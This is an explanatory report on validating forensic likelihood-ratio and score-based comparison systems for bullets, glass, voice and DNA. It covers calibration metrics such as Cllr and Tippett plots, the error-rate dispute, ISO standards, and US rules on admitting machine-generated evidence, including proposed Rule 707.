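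Even with the right inputs and objective, a classifier has difficulty learning about rare items from pairs. Among 10,000 pairs of strangers, the expected number in which both are AB negative is 0.36, so the training data would probably contain no such pair and the classifier's estimate of the match's strength would be a guess. Counting individuals is much more efficient, because about 60 of 10,000 people are AB negative and an analyst who knows that strangers' groups are independent can square that frequency. A probability model of the measurements uses such knowledge directly, while a classifier has to learn it from the pairs. This disadvantage is greatest for rare items, where the true ratios are largest.

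### Training a model of the measurements

In work on glass published in September 2026, Vergeer tries to keep the advantages of both approaches. Vergeer starts from the standard two-level model, in which one normal distribution describes how glass panels differ from each other and another describes how repeated measurements of one panel differ. Analysts usually choose the parameters that make the observed measurements most probable. The resulting likelihood ratios can be badly wrong if the distributions are not normal, and the averages of these panels are not normally distributed.

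Vergeer instead trained the parameters to lower the Cllr. Because 1,053 panels is a small dataset for this kind of training, Vergeer repeated the whole process with 21 random splits of the panels into training, validation and test sets.

The standard version of the trained model had an average Cllr of 0.22, worse than the 0.15 of the best earlier system that modelled the measurements directly. Two changes improved it greatly, one allowing the questioned and known items to vary by different amounts and the other allowing some panels to be more variable than others, by an uncertain amount. The best version reached 0.034, still worse than the best recalibrated system. Its advantage over the earlier direct model is only approximate, because that model's 0.15 came from German casework and not from the same glass.

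The model's main advantage is that its ratio is a similarity divided by a typicality, but training somewhat weakened this. The model splits the 18 measurements into 18 independent combinations and adds up the evidence from each. For many combinations, the within-panel variation after training was much larger than the variation in the data, which made them nearly useless for telling panels apart. A few others mainly shifted all the ratios in one direction. Vergeer had not expected either effect. Both improved the Cllr, but they mean that the numerator no longer accurately describes how measurements of one panel vary, so an expert should be careful about calling it "similarity".

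The largest ratios also remained unreliable. In the run with the best validation result, the most extreme ratios were about ten times too strong. In a typical run, a few different-source pairs received large ratios in favour of a common source. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000 or lower, using that run's ratios was worse than ignoring the glass. A case that begins with 1,001 equally likely sources has prior odds of 1 to 1,000.

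## Validating the system for casework

Vergeer ran the glass model on panels of known origin and found that some of its ratios were about ten times too strong. Validation extends this check to the whole system, from the handling of the items to the reported ratio. *Validation in Forensic Science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2025), a set of principles published by NIST, divides validation into three tasks. The laboratory states what it will use the method for and how well the method must work, measures how well it does work, and decides whether that is good enough.

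*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) sets out in some detail the practical steps that thirteen authors from research, casework and law agreed on for validating systems that calculate likelihood ratios from recordings. Most of these steps also apply to comparisons of bullets, handwriting or shoe prints.

### Choosing the test pairs

To choose test pairs, the laboratory first defines the relevant population, meaning the sources that might have produced the questioned item if the suspect's did not, and describes the condition of the questioned and known items. One item in each test pair should resemble the questioned item and the other the known item. If the case involves a torn bullet from a wall and a clean test shot, each test pair should contain a torn bullet and a clean one, fired with similar ammunition. The tests of the bullet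 forest compared test shots with other test shots, so their error rates are a poor guide to such a case.

No source in the test may have contributed to the training data, including the data used to convert scores into likelihood ratios. Otherwise, leakage makes the system appear to perform better than it does. A laboratory with few sources can use cross-validation, which means fitting the system repeatedly, each time without the sources under test. In voice comparison, for example, an analyst testing two recordings of speaker A fits the conversion on scores that do not involve A. If the test compares A with speaker B, the analyst leaves out every score that involves either speaker.

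Morrison and colleagues leave it to the practitioner to judge whether the test data are close enough to the case, and want the practitioner to tell the court that this was a judgement. Because it is made early in the process, it leaves less room for bias than a judgement about the conclusion would. The practitioner's report should also describe the data fully enough for another expert to disagree. A practitioner who can neither find nor collect suitable data should not run the comparison.

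Validation has to test the people and equipment as well as the software. Swofford and colleagues note that a program with fixed logic always gives the same output for the same input, so a laboratory can rely partly on other people's tests of it. But the input depends on who scanned the bullet, which instrument they used, how well they scanned it, and what the operator excludes. Hare and colleagues left out four damaged lands, which is reasonable in research, but a laboratory that would try to compare such lands in casework needs to know how it performs on them.

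People may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Morrison (2025), in the letter *Commentary on*, cites an experiment by Scurich and colleagues in which a laboratory slipped test comparisons into firearms examiners' ordinary work. The examiners answered "inconclusive" substantially more often when they realised that a comparison was a test. An operator who chooses which part of a bullet to scan might likewise choose differently in a test.

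### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

The test produces two lists of likelihood ratios, one for same-source pairs and one for different-source pairs. Cllr, the log-likelihood-ratio cost, reduces them to a single number:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source pairs]

A same-source pair gets almost no penalty if its ratio is very large and a heavy penalty if its ratio is far below 1. The reverse holds for different-source pairs. A system that always reports a ratio of 1 gets a penalty of log₂(2) = 1 for every pair, so its Cllr is 1. Each penalty is the log-loss from the training section, in base 2, for someone who starts with even odds and updates them with the ratio. Cllr weights the same-source and different-source averages equally, however many pairs of each kind there are.

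Suppose a small test has four pairs of each kind.

| Same-source ratio | Penalty | Different-source ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 20 | 4.39 |
| Average | 0.48 | Average | 1.28 |

Half the sum of the two averages gives a Cllr of 0.88, only slightly better than always reporting a ratio of 1. Most of the total penalty comes from the different-source pair with a ratio of 20. If that ratio had been 2, its penalty would have been 1.58 instead of 4.39, and Cllr would have been 0.53. The ratios for the same two pairs would still have supported the wrong hypothesis, but less strongly overall.

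#### Discrimination and calibration

A high Cllr can mean that the system does not separate same-source from different-source pairs, or that it separates them but assigns them the wrong likelihood ratios. To tell these apart, an analyst applies the pool-adjacent-violators method to the test likelihood ratios and recalculates Cllr. The result, Cllr-min, measures discrimination because it is what remains of Cllr after the best possible conversion. The difference between Cllr and Cllr-min measures calibration.

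In the example, the method changes the two lowest different-source ratios to 0, both ratios of 0.5 to 1, the ratio of 5 and both ratios of 20 to 2, and the ratio of 100 to infinity. The recalculated cost is 0.59, so about 0.59 of the original 0.88 comes from poor discrimination and the remaining 0.29 from poor calibration.

Squaring all eight ratios leaves their order unchanged, so Cllr-min stays at 0.59. But 20 becomes 400 and 0.5 becomes 0.25, and Cllr rises to 1.42, so a court would do better to ignore this system than to use it.

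Published systems show both poor calibration and poor discrimination. Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, list a study of genuine and forged Italian signatures with a Cllr of 0.655 and a Cllr-min of 0.021. Nearly all of that Cllr came from poor calibration, so a better conversion from scores to likelihood ratios might have removed most of it. A study of text messages had a Cllr of 1.29 and a Cllr-min of 0.96, so even perfect calibration would have left that system almost useless.

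#### What counts as a pass

Morrison and colleagues argue that the only logically justified pass mark for Cllr is 1. A calibrated system with a Cllr of 0.9 mostly gives likelihood ratios close to 1, but weak evidence still has value. Three independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 5 each have a combined ratio of 125. Dismissing each one because it is weak is a version of the defence attorney's fallacy.

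A Cllr below 1 does not guarantee that a system is well calibrated, and Cllr describes performance only at even prior odds. In a typical run, Vergeer's glass model had a Cllr far below 1 but performed worse than using no evidence at all when the prior odds were 1 to 1,000. An empirical cross-entropy plot shows such problems by repeating the calculation over a range of prior odds.

Cllr also penalizes both kinds of error equally. A likelihood ratio of 20 for an innocent suspect receives the same penalty as a ratio of 1/20 for a guilty one. Van Lierop and colleagues think it debatable whether that is appropriate in forensic work. A court that considers a wrongful conviction much worse than a wrongful acquittal should therefore look separately at the two averages that make up Cllr.

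### Tippett plots and misleading evidence

A Tippett plot shows every likelihood ratio from the test. In Morrison and colleagues' version, the horizontal axis is the logarithm of the ratio. The curve rising to the right gives the share of same-source pairs with a ratio at or below each value, and the curve rising to the left gives the share of different-source pairs with a ratio at or above it. A good system's curves cross low and slope gently, because most of its ratios lie far from zero on the correct side. Some laboratories instead plot the share of ratios above each value for both kinds of pair, in which case a wide vertical gap between the curves indicates a good system.

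The heights of the curves at a ratio of 1 are the rates of misleading evidence: the share of same-source pairs with ratios below 1 and the share of different-source pairs with ratios above 1. In the eight-pair example, both rates are 25%, and they stay at 25% when the ratio of 20 becomes 2. Because the rates do not reflect the size of the ratios, they need to accompany a measure that does, such as Cllr.

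Poor calibration is often visible in the plot. If both curves lie too far to the right, all the ratios are too high. If the curves are too steep, the ratios are too close to 1, and if they are too shallow, the ratios are too far from 1. At most 1% of different-source pairs should reach a ratio of 100, so if 3% of them do in a large test, the system overstates the evidence.

The plot also gives a range for judging the ratio in the case. Suppose the test ratios ran from 1/1,000 to 100 and the system gives 10,000 for the case. Morrison and colleagues call such a result suspicious. The likely explanation is a mistake, perhaps test data that came from the wrong population or did not match the condition of the recordings. They would accept a value just beyond the range.

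### How many pairs are enough

If a system makes no errors in n independent test comparisons, the laboratory can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/n. If the true error rate is p, the probability of no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) for small p and falls to 5% when np is about 3. With 100 comparisons the true rate could still be 3%, and with 10,000 it could be 0.03%, or 1 in 3,300.

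Suppose the system reports a ratio of a million. This implies that different-source pairs score this high at most once in a million comparisons. If the laboratory tested 10,000 independent different-source pairs and none scored as high, the true frequency could be as much as 1 in 3,300. The test would then show only that the ratio is at least about 3,300 if every same-source pair scored that high, or about 830 if a quarter of them did. The remaining factor of several hundred or more comes from the model's assumptions.

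Testing the claim directly would take about three million independent different-source pairs with no failures. If each gun may appear in only one pair, that requires about six million guns. A collection of 1,000 guns gives 499,500 pairs of different guns, but only 500 pairs if no gun is used twice. The 499,500 pairs contain more information than the 500, as Veneri Guarch's simulations suggest, but much less than 499,500 independent pairs would.

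Cllr may also not reflect rare, severe errors. Suppose a system gives one in every 1,000 different-source pairs a likelihood ratio of a million. A test with 100 independent different-source pairs would have about a 90% chance of containing no such pair, and Cllr would then be unaffected by the error. If the test did contain one, that pair alone would add about 0.1 to Cllr.

Swofford and colleagues give no general minimum number of pairs. The number depends on what the laboratory needs to show, for example that a performance measure is above some threshold even at the lower end of its uncertainty interval. They consider it impossible to interpret a performance figure meaningfully without its uncertainty.

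### The Evofinder study

One of the largest tests of a bullet score used Evofinder, a commercial system whose algorithms are hidden from the examiners who use it. Most Chinese provinces require police pistols to be test-fired three times before an officer receives them. In *Objective evaluation of similarity scores derived by Evofinder® system*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used this rule to collect 3,000 bullets from 1,000 new Norinco QSZ-92 pistols, all fired with the same 9-millimetre ammunition. Four bullets were deformed, which left 2,996.

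Evofinder gives scores from 0 to 1 for three kinds of mark: the lands, the grooves, and the slippage mark, made as the bullet enters the rifling and starts to turn. The researchers compared the first bullet from each pistol with all the others, which produced nearly 2,000 same-gun scores and 3 million different-gun scores for each kind of mark. They used kernel densities to convert the scores into likelihood ratios.

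| Mark | AUC | Different-gun pairs with a ratio above 1 | Same-gun pairs with a ratio below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands | 0.9996 | 0.007% | 0.1% |
| Grooves | 0.995 | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Slippage mark | 0.933 | 3.5% | 16% |

For lands, only 221 of the 3 million different-gun pairs had a ratio above 1, and 1,990 of the 1,996 same-gun pairs had a ratio of at least 1,000. Dong and colleagues also trained a classifier on all three scores together. It missed two same-gun pairs and wrongly matched six different-gun pairs.

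The study is weaker as a validation for casework. The researchers report no separate test set, so they seem to have tested the density curves and the classifier on the same scores used to build them. All the pistols were new and of one model, and all the bullets were undamaged, whereas a bullet from a crime scene may be a fragment of a different brand of ammunition, fired from a worn barrel. The researchers also left out comparisons that Evofinder could not complete, including 11 of the 1,996 same-gun comparisons of slippage marks, but in casework the laboratory has to report such failures.

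The paper does not give a Cllr, but its published counts allow a rough check of calibration. Same-gun pairs should get ratios below 0.1 less than a tenth as often as different-gun pairs do. For the slippage mark, the counts in each band imply that at most about 96 of the 1,985 same-gun pairs should have had such ratios, but 138 did. These ratios therefore overstated the evidence for different guns, even on the data used to fit the curves.

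The highest land score, 0.945, came from a pair labelled as different guns, while the best same-gun pair scored 0.925. Different-gun land scores averaged 0.181 with a standard deviation of 0.019, so the top-scoring pair was 40 standard deviations above that average. Dong and colleagues do not discuss this pair. One possible explanation is a mislabelled bullet, like those in Rethwisch and Hofmann's barrel D. If the label is right, two different pistols produced a ratio of more than 1,000 in favour of a single gun having fired both bullets, and a court would want an explanation.

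Morrison and Enzinger object that such scores ignore typicality. Dong and colleagues reply that, if so, their own ratios are too low, which would only strengthen their conclusions. That does not follow, because ignoring typicality also made some ratios too high in Morrison and Enzinger's simulation.

### Comparing published results

Van Lierop and colleagues tried to establish what a good Cllr is. They found 136 publications on automated or partly automated likelihood-ratio systems, from April 2006 to October 2022. Of these, 80 reported a Cllr, and 45 of those also reported a Cllr-min. Nearly all the speaker recognition studies reported a Cllr, but none of the DNA studies did. Only one of the ten firearms entries in their list has a Cllr value, 0.351 for cartridge cases.

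The Cllr values showed no clear pattern. They tended to be better for glass and paint than for signatures, as expected, but they varied widely within each field. The data seem to have mattered as much as the system, and possibly more. One study of face comparison used the proficiency tests that the European network of forensic laboratories ran in seven years. Its best Cllr was 0.12 on the 2011 test and 1.66 on the 2020 test, and it was above 1 in three of the seven years.

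A laboratory that reports a Cllr of 0.12 has therefore not shown that its system is better than one with 0.5, because it may have tested on easier pairs. A second face study used four of the same proficiency tests, and both studies had poor results on the 2012 test, with values of 1.05 and 1.23. The first study did much better on the 2011 test (0.12 against 0.43) but worse on the 2017 test (0.69 against 0.50). Systems can be compared fairly only on the same data, so Van Lierop and colleagues recommend public benchmark data sets.

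A calibrated system's likelihood ratios should move closer to 1 under harder conditions. Morrison's letter describes a voice-comparison system that behaved this way as the questioned recording got shorter. An uncalibrated system may keep giving strong ratios that are more often wrong. A single Cllr for a mixture of long and short recordings would not show which way a system behaves.

More recent tests of trained models meet only some of the conditions for casework. McCarthy and colleagues used only four phones, Patten and colleagues used results from their test pistols to choose which stage of training to report, and Vergeer's glass measurements all came from one laboratory. Each of these systems would need a further test before a prosecutor could use it on an item from elsewhere.

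### The dispute over error rates

In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) recommended that examiners report a match or non-match with its error rates. It also asked for studies showing that each forensic method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate. For methods that rely on an examiner's judgement, it recommended black-box studies, in which many examiners judge many pairs of samples of known origin and researchers count the wrong answers. Without estimates of accuracy, PCAST wrote, an examiner's statement that two samples are similar "has no probative value".

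This proposal is appealing because it needs no theory of how examiners or programs reach their answers. A laboratory can test an opaque classifier with a cut-off the same way it tests a human examiner.

Evett, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Finding the way forward for forensic science in the US*, reject the proposal. They object that it forces the expert to give a yes-or-no answer instead of reporting how strongly the findings support one proposition over the other. They compare the expert to a weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of sun. If it rains, the forecast was unhelpful but not wrong. They want tests in which experts give weights of evidence and learn from the results, aiming for large likelihood ratios when a proposition is true and small ones when it is false.

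They also deny that data can replace judgement. Suppose an analyst needs to know how common a certain material is on clothing in one town. The only survey comes from an earlier year, another town and a slightly different social group. The survey data alone cannot show whether it is relevant, so somebody has to decide. In their view, writing such decisions into software only moves the judgement to the developer.

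An invented example shows what an average error rate can hide. Suppose a black-box study has equal numbers of easy and hard comparisons.

| Comparisons | Same-source pairs identified | Different-source pairs wrongly identified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 0.1% | 950 |
| Hard | 65% | 1.5% | 43 |
| All | 80% | 0.8% | 100 |

An expert who reported a likelihood ratio of 100 in every case would understate an easy comparison by a factor of 9.5 and overstate a hard one by a factor of 2.3. Examiners also differ, so a ratio based on pooled results can be wrong in the same way for an individual examiner. For this reason, Morrison's letter to the journal is critical of two proposals to convert examiners' conclusions into likelihood ratios using pooled results. Morrison suggests starting from the pooled results and updating them with blind tests of the examiner in the case, so that the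 examiner's own record gradually counts for more.

This criticism applies to classifiers too. A program has no personal record, but its error rate still depends on the condition of the items. Evett and colleagues are right that a single error rate is a poor measure of the evidence in one case, but their alternative also depends on tests with known answers. One day's weather cannot show that an 80% forecast of sun was wrong, but if only half the days with that forecast are sunny, the forecaster is badly calibrated, and only records can show this. In this respect, PCAST's demand for data is still justified. Swofford and colleagues want the laboratory to store the result of every test with a description of the items, and to report performance both overall and for comparisons close to the one in the case. This would partly satisfy both sides.

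#### Can a test show that a ratio has the right size?

Neumann and Ausdemore object that scores can overstate or understate the evidence in particular cases, and even a perfect test of average performance would not reveal this. In the blood-group example, suppose a laboratory tested, on millions of pairs, the score that records only whether the groups agree. It would find perfect calibration and a Cllr of 0.49, compared with 0.46 for the full likelihood ratio. The two systems look almost equally good, but for an AB negative match the likelihood ratio based on the score is 3.5 and the full likelihood ratio is 167.

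The tester could find the problem by looking only at AB negative suspects, since strangers seldom share their blood type. But the tester would need to know which characteristic to look at and have enough rare items to test. For bullets, nobody has a list of the rare kinds of marks. A validation can therefore show that ratios of about 100 are right on average for a class of comparisons, but not that 100 is the best figure for the two bullets in the case.

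Vergeer found that every usual type of calibrated ratio does better, on average, than the prior odds alone, which still justifies using a validated score where nothing better exists. Neumann also co-wrote the voice-comparison consensus, which avoids part of the problem by calibrating only scores that account for typicality.

### What the standards require

According to the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance on validation, the judge in *R v Sean Hoey* quoted a parliamentary committee that had called the lack of an agreed validation protocol "entirely unsatisfactory". The Regulator took up the post in 2008 and has since published a protocol for England and Wales.

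The international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, defines validation as objective evidence that a method meets the requirements for its intended use. Most accredited forensic laboratories work under it, but unlike the newer ISO 21043 series, it was not written for them. According to NIST, Part 3 of ISO 21043 covers the validation of methods of analysis. Part 4, on interpretation, was published in June 2025 and applies to statistical models as well as human judgement.

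ISO 21043 requires interpretation methods to be documented and suitable for their intended use ("shall" in ISO's vocabulary), but only recommends that relevant validation studies support them ("should"). European Accreditation (2025), the body that coordinates the accreditation of laboratories in Europe, refers forensic laboratories to the fourth and fifth parts of the series for guidance on opinions. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) advises laboratories on how to conform to the series while using methods calibrated and validated under casework conditions.

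The voice-comparison consensus is much more specific, but it consists of recommendations and has no official force. It asks the practitioner to give the court the following:

- the two propositions and the relevant population
- the condition of both recordings
- a description of the calibration and test data, and the reasons for considering them suitable
- the Cllr and a Tippett plot, with any sign of poor calibration
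- an opinion on whether the test results support the ratio in the case

If the test shows poor calibration, the practitioner should not go on to compare the recordings in the case.

Not all voice experts accept this as the only way to show validity. In *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists*, Kirchhübel and colleagues (2023) defend analysts who compare voices by ear and by acoustic measurement, and propose validating that approach by testing the individual expert's competence. They say that insisting on a single way to show validity contradicts the literature, including the consensus itself. The consensus covers only systems that produce numerical likelihood ratios from data and statistical models. A trained classifier falls within that scope once a laboratory converts its score into a likelihood ratio, so testing the expert's competence would not be enough to validate it.

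## Getting the score admitted as evidence

However well a laboratory has validated its system, a jury hears the score only if a judge admits it. American judges apply one of two tests. The older test requires that the relevant scientific community generally accept the method. It comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision about an early lie detector, and is still used in some states, including New York, Pennsylvania, Illinois and Washington. Federal courts and most other states follow the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), under which the judge decides whether the method is reliable.

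In *Daubert*, parents blamed an anti-nausea drug for their children's birth defects, and the Court had to decide which scientific opinions a jury could hear. It told trial judges to act as gatekeepers and suggested five things to consider: whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has passed peer review, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether it is generally accepted. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's duty to all experts, so it also covers firearms examiners.

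Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now sets out the requirements. The side offering the expert, called the proponent, must show the judge that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury
- the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case

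The words "more likely than not" were added to the rule in December 2023. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the change was made because many courts had treated the rule's requirements as questions of weight, which juries decide, instead of admissibility. A judge who took that view could admit a classifier tested on too few guns and leave the defence to point out the weakness. Under the amended rule, the judge has to decide whether the classifier was tested on enough guns.

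The amendment also changed the fourth requirement, which now covers the expert's opinion as well as the work behind it. In its note on the amendment, the committee wrote that judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of a forensic method's error rate, and that an expert who compares features may not claim more than the method can support.

### Taking a score through the requirements

Suppose a prosecutor calls an examiner who ran the bullet forest on a suspect's pistol and wants to report a likelihood ratio of 2,500.

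The ratio has to help the jury with the question in the case. A raw vote share of 0.87 probably would not, because jurors would mistake it for an 87% probability. A likelihood ratio is better, but if the laboratory calculated it from random pairs of guns, it applies to the common-source question, while the jury wants to know about one pistol. Judges call this a problem of "fit". The examiner can address it by stating which pairs the ratio came from and why they suit the case. Few published systems come with such an explanation, because their developers had no particular case in mind.

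Sufficient data means enough sources of the right kind. Hare and colleagues trained their random forest on 10,384 pairs of lands, but the lands came from only ten Ruger barrels. If the suspect's pistol is another make, the proponent has almost no relevant training data. The data must also support the size of the reported ratio. Since 10,000 different-source pairs can support a ratio of about 2,500 at most, an examiner who reported a ratio of a million from those pairs would have trouble meeting this requirement even if the method were otherwise sound.

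To show that the method is reliable, the proponent can usually cite published tests of the score, but it matters more what those tests measured. Studies of the bullet forest show how well it separates same-source from different-source pairs, but they provide little evidence about whether a reported likelihood ratio of 2,500 should have been 250. The proponent therefore needs the laboratory's own calibration tests, done on guns not used in training.

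A likelihood-ratio system has no single error rate, which can cause confusion at a hearing. Hare and colleagues' figures are for a 50% cut-off, which the examiner in this example is not using. A more useful figure is the share of different-source test pairs, from bullets in similar condition, that got a ratio of 2,500 or more, with its upper confidence limit. An examiner who reports an error rate of zero should expect to be asked how many independent guns were in the test.

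Standards controlling the method's use would include a written protocol for scanning, a rule for rejecting damaged lands, a cap on the ratio and a fixed version of the software. The last requirement is specific to trained models. If the developer retrains the forest on more bullets, the same two lands can get a different score, and the earlier validation does not cover the new version. Research tools seldom have a written scanning protocol because nobody has used them in casework.

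General acceptance is the hardest requirement for a trained score to meet, and in a *Frye* state it decides the matter. Statisticians disagree in print about whether anyone should use score-based ratios, and a defence lawyer can show this by citing the papers by Neumann and Ausdemore and by Morrison. The proponent's best reply is to make a more modest claim, since a scientific community might accept Garton and colleagues' case for scores as decision aids while rejecting a stronger claim. Much also depends on which community the judge considers relevant, because firearms examiners, statisticians and engineers may disagree about whether the method is accepted.

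The fourth requirement is about the case itself, and a test on clean bullets does not show that the method works on a torn bullet recovered from a wall. The judge should also consider the examiner's proposed testimony. "The marks are 2,500 times more probable if this pistol fired the bullet" may be a reliable application of the method. The method does not justify testifying that "this pistol fired the bullet", because that conclusion also depends on the prior odds, which the method does not supply.

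### What courts have done with computed comparisons

Most rulings on software that calculates likelihood ratios concern DNA mixtures, in which a sample contains DNA from several people. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix use a probability model of how a given combination of people would produce the peaks in the laboratory's measurements. They try very many combinations and calculate how probable the observed peaks are with and without the suspect. Laboratories estimate some of the model's settings from their own data, but it is not a classifier trained on labelled pairs to tell a match from a non-match. Its output is a feature-based likelihood ratio.

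In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a murder conviction in which the TrueAllele program had linked the defendant to DNA on the victim's body and on the amplifier cord used to strangle him. The court agreed that the program met the *Frye* test, relying on validation studies, peer-reviewed papers and its use elsewhere. Two years earlier, in *People v. Williams*, the same court had ruled that the trial judge should have held a *Frye* hearing before admitting results from a program that New York City's medical examiner had built for its own use. The court did not think approval by a program's developers could replace outside scrutiny, but it let the conviction stand because the error was harmless.

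In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court applied the *Daubert* factors to STRmix and reversed a trial judge who had excluded it. On error rates, the court cited a study that compared DNA mixtures with about 300,000 people who had not contributed to them. The program wrongly favoured inclusion about 1% of the time, mostly with low likelihood ratios. The court thus accepted a rate of misleading evidence as the error rate of a system that reports likelihood ratios.

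That part of the reasoning should carry over to a trained score. A laboratory can also cite these cases to show that a judge may admit a ratio from software that few people could check by hand. It cannot rely on their finding of general acceptance, because the DNA programs are based on the genetics of inheritance and surveys of how common each variant is, while a bullet score is based on whatever pairs the laboratory managed to collect. The ruling against the medical examiner's program applies, because a laboratory that trains a classifier and is the only one to validate it is in much the same position.

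FRStat, a fingerprint program developed under Henry Swofford's leadership, is closer to the systems that researchers have built for bullets. The US Army's crime laboratory began including a figure from FRStat in its reports of fingerprint comparisons in 2017. The examiner marks corresponding minutiae on the two prints, and FRStat scores how closely they agree and compares the score with those of prints from known sources. People wrote the scoring rules, so FRStat is not a trained classifier either, and its score measures similarity but not how rare the arrangement is. A laboratory's routine use of a method is some evidence that the method is accepted, but use by a small community is weak evidence of the general acceptance that *Frye* requires.

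No American court seems to have published a ruling on whether a trained classifier's score for a common source is admissible. A federal judge in Brooklyn held a *Daubert* hearing on automatic voice comparison in 2015, but the defendants pleaded guilty before the judge ruled. The nearest ruling on a trained model is *State v. Puloka* (2024), in which a Washington trial judge applied *Frye* and excluded a phone video that the defence had enhanced with machine-learning software, because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the technique. The video was not a comparison, but a court applying *Frye* to a bullet score would also ask whether the relevant experts generally accept the method.

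#### Experts who rely on tools they cannot explain

Judges have had more practice with experts who use somebody else's software. Daniel Capra, a law professor who drafts for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, collected such cases in an April 2026 memorandum to the committee. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a damages expert valued eight patents with two commercial tools. The court rejected the first tool because the expert could not explain how it calculated its scores. The expert understood the second, but had given its inputs, including the number of inventors, equal weight without explaining why they bore on a patent's value.

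An examiner with a bullet score could fail in either way. One who knows only that the program returned 0.87 is like the expert with the first tool. Another might list the forest's seven features but have no reason to think they separate barrels of the suspect's make, which is the fault the court found with the second tool.

In *Matter of Weber*, a New York court rejected calculations that an expert had checked with Microsoft Copilot. The expert could not recall the prompt, and the court got different answers when it tried the question more than once. A trained forest, by contrast, returns the same score each time for the same scan, provided that the laboratory has kept the scan and the version of the software it used.

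*Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025) reached the opposite result. After finishing a report that a splitting maul was defective, an engineer asked ChatGPT to confirm the opinion. The court saw little risk in that because the opinion rested on decades of experience. A firearms examiner might likewise decide by eye and then run the score as a check, and the judge might admit the examiner's opinion on that basis without testing the score. But jurors would hear that a computer's result supported the examiner's, and could give that result far more weight than the judge in *Ferlito* gave the engineer's use of ChatGPT.

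Legal scholars disagree about whether courts should admit evidence from systems that nobody can fully explain. In a 2024 article excerpted in Capra's memorandum, Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue that *Daubert* tests the method and not the result, so a judge who cannot follow a neural network from input to conclusion should exclude it. They describe a program that learned to recognise horses from a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney think that satisfactory independent testing can replace an explanation, though they found little such testing of programs used in the justice system.

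The horse program also limits the second argument, because it would have passed any test that used pictures with the same tag. A cartridge-case network may likewise do well on guns it has already seen. Testing can replace explanation only if the test data lack the accidental clues in the training data, so whoever designs the test needs some idea of what those clues might be. The bullet forest is easier to defend than a network that works on whole images, because an examiner can check each of its seven features against the scan.

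### Output offered without an expert

All of this assumes that an expert testifies. A police technician might instead scan two bullets and read the jury the ratio on the screen. Rule 702 regulates expert testimony, and the technician does not claim to be an expert. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions based on specialised knowledge, but the technician can say that the opinion came from the machine.

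Finally, the score must be authenticated under Rule 901, which requires the proponent to show that an item is what they say it is. For the output of a process, that includes evidence that the process "produces an accurate result". The standard is low because the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the output authentic, and may have to admit it despite personal doubts. Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate can replace a witness's testimony on authenticity.

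Two recent cases show how this works. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman hid an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to herself and followed it to the defendant's home. She could not say how the device worked, but she had first tested it by mailing one to her brother. A federal appeals court held that this was enough. In *United States v. Gogic*, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of decrypted phone messages with only a certificate saying that the files were copies of data held by European police. The court excluded them until someone could show that they were accurate. Capra wrote that this ruling arguably met the concerns behind a new rule, but that relying on authentication was risky and the court had arguably erred by treating a question of reliability as one of authenticity.

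The most troubling of Capra's examples is *Gatlin v. Welle*, a civil suit by a man whom St. Louis police jailed largely because of a wrong face-recognition match. The database consisted mostly of people of colour who had received traffic tickets, and the officers had no training in the software. The court ruled only that his claim against the police department for failing to train the officers could go ahead. It did not decide whether the match was admissible.

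### Proposed Rule 707

The committee began studying artificial intelligence in 2023 and concluded that its output might need a new rule. Furman's report gives the example of a machine-learning program that compares two works of art to determine their similarity. Such a program is a score function. Amending Rule 702 seemed impractical, partly because the committee had just amended it.

The result was draft Rule 707, which would apply the four requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same evidence would be expert testimony coming from a person. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* dates the committee's vote to publish the draft to May 2, 2025. The vote was 8–1, with the Department of Justice opposed. The department was again the only opponent when the parent committee approved publication on June 10, according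 to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). The public could comment from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026.

Of the 59 written comments, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought that "machine-generated" would cover emails and faxes. Others could not tell what counted as a "simple scientific instrument", which the draft exempted. On May 7, 2026 the committee considered three redrafts. The first required an expert to establish reliability before trial, the second ordinarily required one, and the third also required an expert to testify before the jury. Members preferred the second but decided not to publish it.

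| | Published draft, August 2025 | Redraft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Machine-generated evidence that would be expert testimony from a person | Products of artificial intelligence that would be expert testimony from a person |
| Standard | Refers to Rule 702 | Writes out the same requirements |
| Expert | Not required; a November 2025 addition to the draft note expected proof to be difficult without one | Ordinarily required to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence; other proof accepted in exceptional circumstances |
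| Exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts beyond reasonable dispute, which a court can accept without proof |
| Notice to the other side | Left to existing rules on experts | Required |

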